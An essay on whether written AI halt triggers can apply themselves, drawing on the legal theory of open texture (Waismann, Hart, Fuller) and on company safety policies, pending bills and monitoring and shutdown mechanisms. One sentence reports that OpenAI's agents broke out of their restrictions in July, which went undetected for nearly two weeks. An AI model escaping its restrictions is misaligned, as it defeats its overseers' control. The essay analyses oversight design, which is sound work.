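# Open texture and AI halt triggers: whether a written rule can settle its own application

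## What an AI halt trigger is and what it would mean for one to apply itself

An AI halt trigger is a written condition that requires an AI model's training or use to stop once the model meets it. Several AI companies have put such conditions into their safety policies, and legislators and campaigners want to put them into law. Some drafters hope that a halt trigger can be self-executing, meaning that it takes effect when the model reaches the stated capability, without an official or anyone else having to judge whether it should. Philosophers of law have argued for decades about whether written rules can work this way.

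### Models, training and testing

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote line by line. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers repeatedly give the model examples or tasks, compare its output with the output the developer wanted, and adjust the weights slightly. A training run is one instance of this whole process, usually on thousands of chips at once, and developers measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Several of the cases below involve reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and the adjustments favour whatever earned a high score.

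Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually much shorter than the original training. A developer may fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a tester may fine-tune the same model to stop refusing, to see what it can do. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run code, search the web or use other tools, see the results and continue towards a goal without a person guiding each step.

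Testers always give a model software, tools, instructions and a computing budget, which together make up the test setup. A model that fails a task in one setup may complete it in another. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by the AI testing organisation METR, lists fine-tuning, better instructions and better agent software among the changes that can substantially raise a model's measured ability after its main training. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

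### Stopping and safeguarding

Many thresholds in AI policy require the developer to add safeguards rather than halt. These safeguards can include tighter security around the weights or filters on what users can obtain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, has both kinds of threshold. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

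Even the Critical threshold, then, brings a halt that the company can end by its own work, which is the usual pattern. Of the twelve company policies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, eight contain conditions for halting development, and most of the eight make the halt a fallback. Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Microsoft commits to pause when it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Under these policies, whether the company must stop depends on its own findings about both the model and the safeguards.

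Such a threshold is not necessarily an order to stop, as the case of OpenAI's Astra shows. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI and dated 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it two days later, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The release did not appear to breach the framework, which permits a Critical model that has adequate safeguards.

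The conditions themselves usually take one of three forms:

- **Computing power.** Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a US Senate bill, S. 2938, that would cover any system whose training used more than 10^26 operations, though the bill would make the developer submit to federal evaluation and would not make it stop.
- **Test scores.** Magic, a company that builds coding models, undertook to have a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and to halt further development if those tests were not ready.
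- **Described capabilities.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold is to find and exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares thresholds based on computing power, described capabilities and risk. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor proxy for danger because a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. Described capabilities are more closely tied to harm but harder to measure. Risk thresholds specify the probability of a given amount of damage. Aviation regulators use them, drawing on long records of failures that AI developers don't have. Company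 policies now most often use described capabilities.

### Proposals in late 2026

Current proposals differ on whether AI development should stop at all. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the rate at which models improve, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His three steps are outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Other 2026 proposals would impose waiting periods or cap computing power.

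Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and partly as AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass Congress. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. More than sixty organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and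 experts call for a global moratorium*.

The ban in the Sanders and Casar bill is a halt trigger because it allows development up to a described point and no further. A moratorium that starts on a fixed date is not a halt trigger, because it starts regardless of what any model does. The 2023 open letter quoted in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* defined its limit by comparison with an existing model. It called for laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time.

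### Why drafters want a trigger that applies itself

One reason is speed. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. A committee that needs a month to decide on a model may find that the model is no longer the main concern. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it took until 1 September to conclude that Astra did. In the meantime, it paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. But a self-executing rule saves only the time that people spend deciding. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their restrictions in July. No wording would have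 shortened that delay, because nobody yet knew the facts.

Drafters also want rivals to believe the promise. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had said in June that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). A promise to stop at a stated point gives competitors more to rely on than a promise to stop "if the risk is unacceptable", which gives them little because the company judges the risk itself.

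In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing for himself, distinguishes "red-lighting", which simply halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be harder to arrange between countries, since a joint body would struggle to evaluate models without learning their owners' secrets. A halt at a fixed point requires less shared judgement, but each side must still know that the other has reached that point and stopped. Amodei's outside evaluators are meant to provide that knowledge, which clear wording cannot supply.

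The remaining reason to fix a rule beforehand is the pressure on the people who decide. A developer has the most to lose by stopping when it is ahead, and the people who must then decide are the ones who will bear the loss. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A rule fixed beforehand, when it is still easy to promise to stop, would take that decision away from them.

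Sanders's office says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have taken no meaningful steps to honour their pledges to stop or pause. This is too strong for OpenAI, given its August pause, though OpenAI itself chose to pause and decided for how long.

### Three senses of "mechanical"

Calling a halt trigger "mechanical" can mean three things: that no official has a choice about whether to halt, that no one has to interpret the text because its words allow only one reading, or that a machine carries out the rule. People who ask for a mechanical trigger often want all three, but a rule can have any one of these properties without the other two.

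Under the Sanders and Casar ban, anyone who develops superintelligence commits an offence, whatever an official thinks of the project. Someone must still decide how many domains make "a broad range" and whose performance counts as human performance. According to the bill's summary, an agency, not a machine, supervises the destruction of any forbidden system.

A rule can need no interpretation and still do little by itself. Suppose Congress took the figure of 10^26 operations from S. 2938 and provided that the Secretary of Energy *may* stop any training run that exceeds it, and suppose everyone counted operations in the same way. It would then be clear whether a run had exceeded the limit. But the Secretary could still let the run continue, and if the Secretary decided to stop it, engineers would have to shut it down.

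In November 2026, OpenAI described a mechanism that cuts off a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A rule that told staff to use this mechanism "when a model becomes too dangerous" would still leave them to decide what "too dangerous" means and when to act.

Working arrangements mix the three. OpenAI also keeps training off the internet, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. That comes close to being mechanical in every sense, partly because the condition describes an event on a network. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, software pages staff when it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they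 can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. People still examine the alert and stop the work, but much of the choice is gone because doubt counts in favour of stopping.

A self-executing halt trigger needs the first two properties, meaning that it leaves no choice about whether to halt and its text requires no interpretation. It does not need a machine to carry out the halt. Engineers could turn off the computers by hand if everyone could see that the condition had been met and everyone was bound to stop.

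### The specimen trigger

The following invented rule is simple enough to serve as a specimen:

> Training of an AI model must stop once the model can do the work of a skilled AI researcher.

The specimen trigger resembles OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post criticising the Preparedness Framework, quotes that threshold, one branch of which is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The specimen sets a lower bar, skilled rather than superhuman, and has no clause that lets training resume once safeguards exist.

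The word "must" removes the choice, and the rule doesn't mention machines. The remaining question is whether anyone has to interpret it. Imagine a model that designs and runs experiments as well as a good researcher but chooses poor problems to work on. It can do this only as a group of several hundred agents, whose computing costs more than a researcher's salary. Its developers could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it "can do the work".

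A drafter will want to answer with a definition. The same post proposes halting when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. This replaces the disputed phrase with a measurement, but it also introduces new terms, which may have to be applied to cases their drafter did not foresee. Philosophers of law call this possibility open texture. Could more redrafting of this kind ever turn the specimen into a rule that settles its own application, or must someone always decide whether a given model falls under it?

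## Open texture: why a definition cannot foresee every case

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that nobody can completely define a word for things in the physical world. He made the argument in *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted 1968), a symposium paper about meaning rather than law. It argued against verificationism, the theory that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking whether it is true. Waismann called his idea *Porosität der Begriffe*, "the porosity of concepts". William Kneale, who spoke at the same symposium, suggested the English name "open texture".

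### Waismann's argument

Suppose someone says that there is a cat next door. A visitor goes to look, strokes the animal and hears it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Waismann asked whether the visitor should then call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Even knowing everything about the animal might not settle the question. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the term nor the facts determine whether the term applies.

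Waismann's other main example was gold, which chemists could identify by its spectrum, the characteristic lines in the light it gives off. He imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but also emitted a new kind of radiation. He expected the objection that such things do not happen, and answered that they might, which was enough to show that a definition cannot foresee every case.

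His argument has five steps:

1. No description of a physical thing is complete. However much anyone writes about a chair's shape, material and history, there is always something to add.
2. People who define a term pick out a limited number of features, usually the ones that separate the thing from whatever they might confuse it with. They distinguish gold from silver or from alloys, and stop there.
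3. Something could therefore turn up that has every feature in the definition and also a further feature, one that nobody considered and that gives people a reason to hesitate.
4. Past usage does not settle what to call it, because nobody has ever decided whether the further feature matters.
5. People can amend the definition to deal with the new case, but the amended definition also picks out a limited number of features, so the same thing can happen again.

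Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, describes how Waismann connected open texture to verification. Waismann argued that because descriptions are incomplete, definitions are too, so no set of observations can finally prove that there is a cat next door. The drafter of a halt trigger can ignore the conclusion about proof, but the incompleteness of definitions is a problem for anyone who hopes to write a rule that needs no interpretation.

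Waismann held that mathematical concepts do not have open texture. Once someone has given a triangle's sides and angles, no further fact could make anyone doubt that it is a triangle. Nobody can check a claim about all even numbers by testing each one, but mathematicians will never find a number and be unsure whether it counts as even.

Step 4 is the easiest to attack. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, and they could insist that anything with that atomic number is gold, whatever it emits. Many philosophers go further and, following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, hold that words such as "gold" refer to a structure in nature, and that science will eventually discover which strange samples share it. Shapiro and Roberts take no side, but they point out that people also classify things for purposes other than science. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, though botanists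 group them with oranges. "Skilled AI researcher" is the name of a job, and employers decide what the job includes, so there is no hidden structure for a future science to discover.

Zeifert (2020) notes in *Rethinking Hart* that Waismann also found open texture in the word "intelligent", because no list of what a person would do in particular circumstances captures everything people mean by it. This example is closer to the specimen trigger than his more exotic ones. The phrase "can do the work of a skilled AI researcher" also covers an indefinite range of performances, and any list of tests samples only some of them.

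A drafter can still choose a list and stand by it. Ogleznev accepts that people can complete a definition by decision, at least until circumstances give them a reason to change it. In practice, people may no longer want to stand by a decision about a legal rule when a strange case arrives.

### Ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim

H. L. A. Hart, Oxford's professor of jurisprudence, brought open texture into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961), mainly in its seventh chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. He was arguing against both formalists, who treat applying a rule as simple deduction, and rule-sceptics, who think that rules hardly constrain judges at all.

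Hart agreed with the formalists that most cases are easy. Law could not exist unless large numbers of people could recognise for themselves what a rule covers. But people recognise the easy cases because similar ones keep recurring and everyone agrees about them. When a case shares only some features with the familiar ones, someone has to decide whether it resembles them closely enough and in the right respects. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but not remove it, because they also consist of general words that someone must interpret. Definitions attached to a halt trigger have the same limit.

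Hart then gave a reason that does not depend on language. Legislators have two connected handicaps, which he called relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim. If the world had only a finite number of features, and legislators knew every way those features could combine, they could decide every case beforehand. He wrote that this "would be a world fit for 'mechanical' jurisprudence". Even then, thirty features that are each either present or absent would combine in more than a billion ways, and legislators would have to decide what to do about every one.

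Drafters of technical rules usually worry about ignorance of fact, but Hart's example of a toy car shows why indeterminacy of aim matters as much. A town that bans vehicles from its park has decided that quiet matters more than motorists' convenience. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The town has never decided whether to give up a little quiet for children's games, so it has no existing aim to consult. Someone must choose between the two interests. That choice makes the town's aim more definite and, as a by-product, settles what "vehicle" means in the rule.

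The same thing can happen to the specimen trigger even when all the facts are known. Some skilled AI researchers spend their careers making models cheaper to run. A model might do all of that work yet be useless for making models more capable, and exhaustive testing might establish this beyond doubt. If the drafters feared AI building ever more powerful AI, they have little reason to stop its training, but if they feared powerful models becoming cheap enough for anyone to run, they have a strong reason. If they never discussed the difference, there is no intention for a court or a company to discover.

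A drafter can avoid the choice by freezing the meaning of the words. The rule might list certain features and require any model that has them to stop, whatever else is true of it. Hart accepted that this makes a rule more predictable, but he objected that it settles future questions "in the dark", before anyone knows what they are, and so forces people to include cases they would have good reason to exclude.

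How serious this problem is depends on the subject. Hart observed that a rule against killing works well, with a few exceptions such as self-defence, because very few circumstances change how people judge a killing. The specimen trigger would work equally well if its drafters wanted a halt regardless of the model's cost, its usefulness to medicine and the strength of the controls around it. Supporters of the Sanders and Casar ban may see superintelligence this way. Most company policies reflect a different view, since they let development resume once the safeguards are good enough.

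### Generality, ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

Drafters often run open texture together with three other properties of words. Small changes to the specimen trigger separate them.

Suppose training must stop once a model "can do the work of a skilled scientist". This is more general than the original, since it covers chemists and geologists as well as AI researchers. If that is more than the drafter wants, a narrower word can replace "scientist". But breadth alone creates no doubt about whether the word applies, because a chemist is plainly a scientist.

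Suppose training must stop once a model "outperforms the best AI researcher". The phrase is ambiguous, because an AI researcher may be a person who studies AI or an AI system that does research. The drafter meant one of these and could have said which.

A trigger that applies once a model can do "much of the work" of a skilled AI researcher is vague. Nine-tenths of the work counts as much of it and a hundredth does not, but there is no sharp boundary between them. Everyone knows beforehand where the doubtful cases will lie, so the drafter can set a cutoff. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres.

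Finally, suppose training must stop once a model "has completed 60 of the 100 research tasks on the attached list". The number removes the vagueness. One task is to make a certain training method a tenth faster. A model that has completed 59 other tasks attempts this one and proves it impossible, because the people who wrote the task measured the original speed wrongly. A human researcher who found this out would have done good work, but the method is no faster than before. The list doesn't specify whether this counts as completing the task, and the aim behind the list may not settle it either. A drafter worried about models that reason like researchers would probably count it, while one worried about faster training might not.

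The drafter can now add a sentence about faulty tasks. A drafter can cover any example of open texture that someone can describe, so the examples tend to sound either contrived or already solved. Waismann therefore described open texture as something like the *possibility* of vagueness. More exact rules can remove existing vagueness, but they cannot guarantee that no new doubt will arise.

Open texture also differs from uncertainty about the facts, such as when a missing log file leaves testers unable to tell whether a model completed 59 tasks or 60. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, a paper that traces the idea to Waismann's friend Ludwig Wittgenstein, criticises Waismann for not properly separating matters of knowledge from matters of meaning. The criticism seems fair, because Waismann's cat example begins with how many checks it takes to be certain and ends with what to call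 the animal. Further testing can help with the first question but not the second.

### A stolen aeroplane

A 1919 Act of Congress made it a crime to move a stolen motor vehicle from one US state to another. Its definition of "motor vehicle" listed cars, trucks and motorcycles, and ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". A court convicted a man named McBoyle under the Act for moving a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

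Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, accepted that "vehicle" could mean something that travels through the air, but in everyday speech the word suggested something that moves on land. He thought people deserved fair warning of what the criminal law forbids. He refused to extend the Act on the guess that Congress would have chosen broader words if it had thought of aircraft. Thornton (2023) records in *Closing In on Open Texture* that Congress later added aircraft to the Act, in 1945.

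The case gives Waismann only weak support, because the aeroplane was not a surprise. Holmes noted that aeroplanes were well known in 1919, although nobody had mentioned them in the congressional debates. The case better supports what Hart wrote about aims, since Congress knew about aeroplanes but had never considered whether it wanted this Act to punish people who stole them. Even the Act's catch-all phrase, presumably included to cover machines missing from the list, depended on the word "vehicle" and so did not settle whether aeroplanes were covered. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took his park example from this case.

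McBoyle went free because the court resolved the doubt against applying the rule. A court could do the same with a halt trigger that carries criminal penalties, as the Sanders and Casar ban would. If it were unsure whether a new kind of system counted as superintelligence, the principle of fair warning would favour the developer.

### Lasers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's negotiators did better than Congress because they expected developments they could not predict. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles. Article II defined an anti-ballistic missile system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of such systems if they were based at sea, in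 the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. Under an accompanying text, Agreed Statement D, if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles", the two countries would discuss specific limits on them and try to agree.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and particle beams in space. Two years later his administration announced a new reading of the treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article II covered only the kinds of component it listed. On his reading, lasers fell under Agreed Statement D alone, so the United States could develop and test them in space as long as it did not deploy them.

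Defenders of the traditional reading, including Senator Sam Nunn and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, replied that the word "currently" made the list a set of examples. They held that a system was anything that countered missiles in flight, by any means, so Article V already banned testing lasers in space. In their view, Agreed Statement D restricted new technology in fixed land-based systems, which the treaty otherwise partly allowed.

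The treaty's text did not settle the argument. The administration maintained that its broad reading was correct but said it would keep its research within the narrow one. Congress then withheld money for tests that only the broad reading would have allowed. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

Some of this was ordinary ambiguity. "Currently consisting of" can introduce either a complete list or a set of examples, and the negotiators could have added "or any other technology". Better wording would probably have prevented Sofaer's argument, but it would not have answered every question about new devices, because Agreed Statement D applied to components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars. A satellite sensor might perform half the functions of a radar and also one that no radar can perform.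 The negotiators could not have settled in 1972 whether such a sensor substitutes for a radar. They sensibly provided for talks instead, but the treaty then relied on a later decision by governments that no longer agreed.

### Whether Hart was writing about the same thing

Several scholars think Hart borrowed Waismann's term for a different and more ordinary problem. Bix's *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991) contrasts Waismann's extreme hypothetical cases with the roller skates and toy cars that Hart wrote about. Thornton adds that "cat" has no known borderline cases, while "vehicle" has always had plenty. On Thornton's reading, Hart's example shows only that legal words are vague. Hart saw it differently, and in a 1991 letter to Bix he described open texture as a feature of any language that uses general terms to classify facts.

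If Thornton is right, drafters have some reason for hope, because Waismann thought more exact rules could cure vagueness. But Zeifert argues that the two philosophers' examples differ only in degree. Circumstances range from the easily predictable to the wholly unforeseeable, and Waismann never specified how strange a case had to be. Waismann also applied his idea to law. In a passage Bix quotes from *The Principles of Linguistic Philosophy*, he called a closed system of laws for all time a "Utopian fantasy" and wrote that people usually notice gaps in the law only when particular events reveal them. Hart's argument survives even if he misused the term, because he presented the two handicaps as a reason separate from the nature of language.

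Bix's other claim is more troublesome. He reads Hart as making mainly a policy argument that officials should have some discretion because rules then produce better results. This argument shows the drawbacks of a rigid rule, but it does not prove that drafters cannot have one. A drafter who fears a dangerous model much more than an unnecessary halt may willingly accept those drawbacks and order every model that completes 60 listed tasks to stop, however harmless it seems. Most surprising facts about a model would then make no difference, but someone would still have to make a fresh decision when a surprise bears on the words of the order itself, as with the model that proved its task impossible.

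### Whether law adds an open texture of its own

Some of Hart's followers hold that the open texture of law goes beyond its language. On this view, even a rule whose words plainly apply may turn out to need an exception that nobody listed. Philosophers call such a rule defeasible. If every legal rule were defeasible, no halt trigger could be self-executing, because someone would always have to consider whether the case deserved an exception.

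Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart and his followers are wrong to think legal rules must always allow new exceptions. It seems that a legal system could forbid its officials to add them. The results might sometimes be foolish, but the rule would still be law. If a halt trigger likewise allowed no new exceptions, open texture would only create uncertainty about whether its words cover a particular case.

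Doubtful words do not always produce a doubtful outcome. David Lyons, whom Thornton quotes, warned against inferring that the law is indeterminate just because its terms or rules are. In *McBoyle*, for example, the word "vehicle" left the matter open, but the court found an answer in the principle of fair warning. A halt trigger could have a similar tie-breaking rule, perhaps one that favours stopping, but someone would still have to recognise that a case was doubtful enough for the rule to apply.

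### Prototypes

Psychologists have another explanation for why definitions don't cover every case. In the 1970s the American psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people sort many things by comparing them with a best example, or prototype, rather than by checking them against a list of necessary features. Flying and hatching from eggs don't define birds, since some birds cannot fly and some other animals hatch from eggs, yet people use the word "bird" with little trouble.

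Zeifert argues that Hart anticipated this theory when he described people comparing doubtful cases with a plain one. This parallel supports Hart's account of how people classify things. It also suggests that a drafter who replaces "skilled AI researcher" with a list of tasks is substituting a different concept rather than uncovering what the phrase means.

Prototype theory gives less help with what a rule ought to cover. A penguin is far from most people's best example of a bird, but nobody doubts that it is one, so distance from the prototype does not show whether something belongs in the category. A model may also resemble the prototype, a human researcher, in its results but not in its methods. People need to know what the rule is for to decide which of these counts, so Hart's point about unsettled aims applies to prototypes as much as to definitions.

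### Whether a bare possibility matters

A practical drafter may accept all of this but think it matters little, since gigantic cats do not exist and chemists have managed well with the word "gold". The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, whom Thornton quotes, thinks law contains so much actual vagueness that lawyers need not worry about possible vagueness. Waismann himself wrote that a concept is good if it fulfils its purpose, and he thought the demand for absolute precision utopian.

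For many rules this is a good answer. Hart, too, thought that people's ability to anticipate the future varies by field. It tends to be weakest where technology is changing what people can do. Shapiro and Roberts borrow the example of the word "mother" from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. For most of history the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who carried the child. Reproductive medicine separated the two, and no study of the word's earlier use could show which woman was the "real" mother. People coped by coining new terms, such as "gestational mother". The Strategic Defense Initiative raised its question about lasers only eleven years after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and AI is now changing much faster than missile defence did then.

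Halt triggers differ from most other rules in two further ways. First, a developer that would lose a great deal by stopping has a motive to find a system that the wording does not clearly cover. The Reagan administration, for example, adopted the broad reading of the treaty when it had lasers to test. Second, a halt trigger may apply only a handful of times, each time to the most advanced model in existence, which is the one its drafters were least able to foresee. A speed limit applies to millions of ordinary drivers, so a few baffling cases hardly affect its usefulness.

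## Wording and purpose: whether clear cases settle themselves

A drafter could accept that every term has open texture and still hope that the specimen trigger will settle ordinary cases. If a model can plainly do the work of a skilled AI researcher, its training must stop, and nobody seems to have anything to decide. Hart believed that rules settle their clear cases in this way, but Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, believed that wording alone never settles a case. Their 1958 exchange in the *Harvard Law Review* is still the usual starting point for the question.

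### The core and the penumbra

Hart's example was the rule against vehicles in a park, which he used again in *The Concept of Law*. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes is less clear. Hart argued that general words must have some standard examples that nobody doubts, or people could not use them to tell each other how to behave. This core of settled meaning is surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, in which the word neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to apply.

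Hart was answering the American legal realists, who emphasised how often the law leaves judges free to decide either way. He thought many of them had studied too many difficult appeals and underestimated how much law is routine. He was also defending legal positivism, the view that people can find out what the law is without first asking what it ought to be. He admitted that judges in the penumbra do have to ask what the law ought to be, so his theory depended on a core of cases where they do not. A self-executing halt trigger also depends on such a core.

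### A truck on a pedestal and two men in a railway station

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that Hart had misdescribed even the easy cases. A judge can exclude a noisy car from the park without considering why the town made the rule, but Fuller argued that the judge still relies on the rule's purpose without noticing. In his view, the judge can skip the question only because every likely purpose, such as quiet or pedestrian safety, leads to the same result.

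Fuller imagined residents who want to mount a Second World War army truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it ugly and object that the rule bans vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck belongs to the core or the penumbra. It seems to be as much a vehicle as any car, but a town that banned vehicles for quiet or safety has no reason to exclude it. The example is meant to show that the rule does not cover something just because it is a standard example of a vehicle.

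Fuller's other example is a law that punishes sleeping in a railway station with a five-dollar fine. The police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who freed the passenger and fined the other man would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expected the answer no. The passenger illustrates the same point as the truck. Fuller uses the man with the blanket to argue the converse, that someone can break a rule without doing what its words describe.

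Most readers will probably accept the passenger's release more easily than the other man's fine. A judge who fines a man for sleeping when he was awake punishes him for something the law does not mention. The man would go free under the principle of fair warning, as McBoyle did.

### Clear words and unclear law

Schauer, reviewing the debate fifty years later, prefers the station example to the park example. A truck fixed to a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle, so someone could say that the park rule never covered it and that the rule's wording and purpose do not conflict. But sleep is a bodily state, and the passenger was certainly in it, so in his case the station rule's wording directly conflicts with good sense.

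Schauer accepts the conflict but rejects Fuller's conclusion that words alone settle nothing. If a veterans' group wanted to plant a bed of poppies as its memorial, nobody would wonder whether the vehicle rule forbade it. The truck is puzzling only because people know, before they ask what the rule is for, that a truck is a vehicle and a poppy is not. They know this from conventions shared by English speakers. Without such conventions, nobody could understand a sentence they had never heard before. Schauer knows nothing about corporate insolvency, but he would understand much of a New Zealand statute on the subject at first reading.

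The language of a rule can therefore be clear when the law is not, because officials may or may not have the power to depart from clear language when it gives a bad result. American courts have gone both ways:

- In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a man who had killed his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. Majority and dissent agreed that New York's statute, read literally, gave him the property. The court refused to let him have it.
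- In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court held that a ban on obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer who arrested a mail carrier.
- In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Court enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" literally, although Congress had very probably meant to include the 31st.
- In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), it enforced the Endangered Species Act to protect the habitat of a three-inch fish, at what the majority conceded was a great cost to the public.

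The judges in these cases did not disagree about what the words meant. Schauer concludes that a legal system chooses whether its officials may set clear words aside to serve a rule's purpose, and that the nature of language does not force the choice. He notes that Hart accepted part of this in 1983, writing that a legal system could use purpose or intention, rather than wording, to separate the core from the penumbra.

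Schauer also points out that most law operates outside courts. A driver who arrives at a park for a picnic sees the sign banning vehicles and turns round. Drafters of self-executing rules want everyone to comply like this. But an AI developer that obeys a halt trigger may lose its lead over its rivals, which is a bigger loss than the driver's afternoon in the park.

### What people count as a vehicle

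Fuller could still be right that purpose affects how people read a rule before they notice any conflict. Brian Tamanaha, an American legal scholar, made this argument in the online journal Jotwell in 2010. Dictionaries define a vehicle as a means of transporting people or goods. A baby stroller fits that definition, yet no police officer would apply the park rule to one. Bicycles fit it too, but Hart was unsure whether the rule covered them. Tamanaha suspects that Hart hesitated because he was considering purpose, since some parks are for quiet walks and others are not.

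A reader of Tamanaha's legal blog post *Revisting Hart v. Fuller* (2008) replied that a definition only approximates a word's meaning. In the reader's example, a woman in the park whose vehicle is complimented by a stranger will think of her car, however far away it is, rather than the stroller in front of her. The reader added that many judges would apply a ban on "wheeled contraptions" to strollers, even if it had the same purpose as a ban on "vehicles".

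Experiments by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia bear on both arguments. His *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) examines whether the tools judges use to find a word's ordinary meaning match how people understand it. Tobia divided 206 people into three groups. The first said whether each of ten things was a vehicle. The second read a dictionary definition of "vehicle", and the third read data on how writers use the word. Tobia replaced "vehicle" with the invented word "ailac" in both texts to keep the readers' existing knowledge of vehicles out of their answers. These two groups then said whether each thing was an ailac. Tobia repeated the experiment, with twenty-five things, on 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 other people. A last round tested ten terms, including "weapon" and "food", on 2,835 people.

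Judges, law students and laypeople gave very similar answers. In each group, about 95% called a car a vehicle, but only about half said the same of a canoe. This is roughly what Hart's account predicts, and the penumbra was no smaller among people with legal training.

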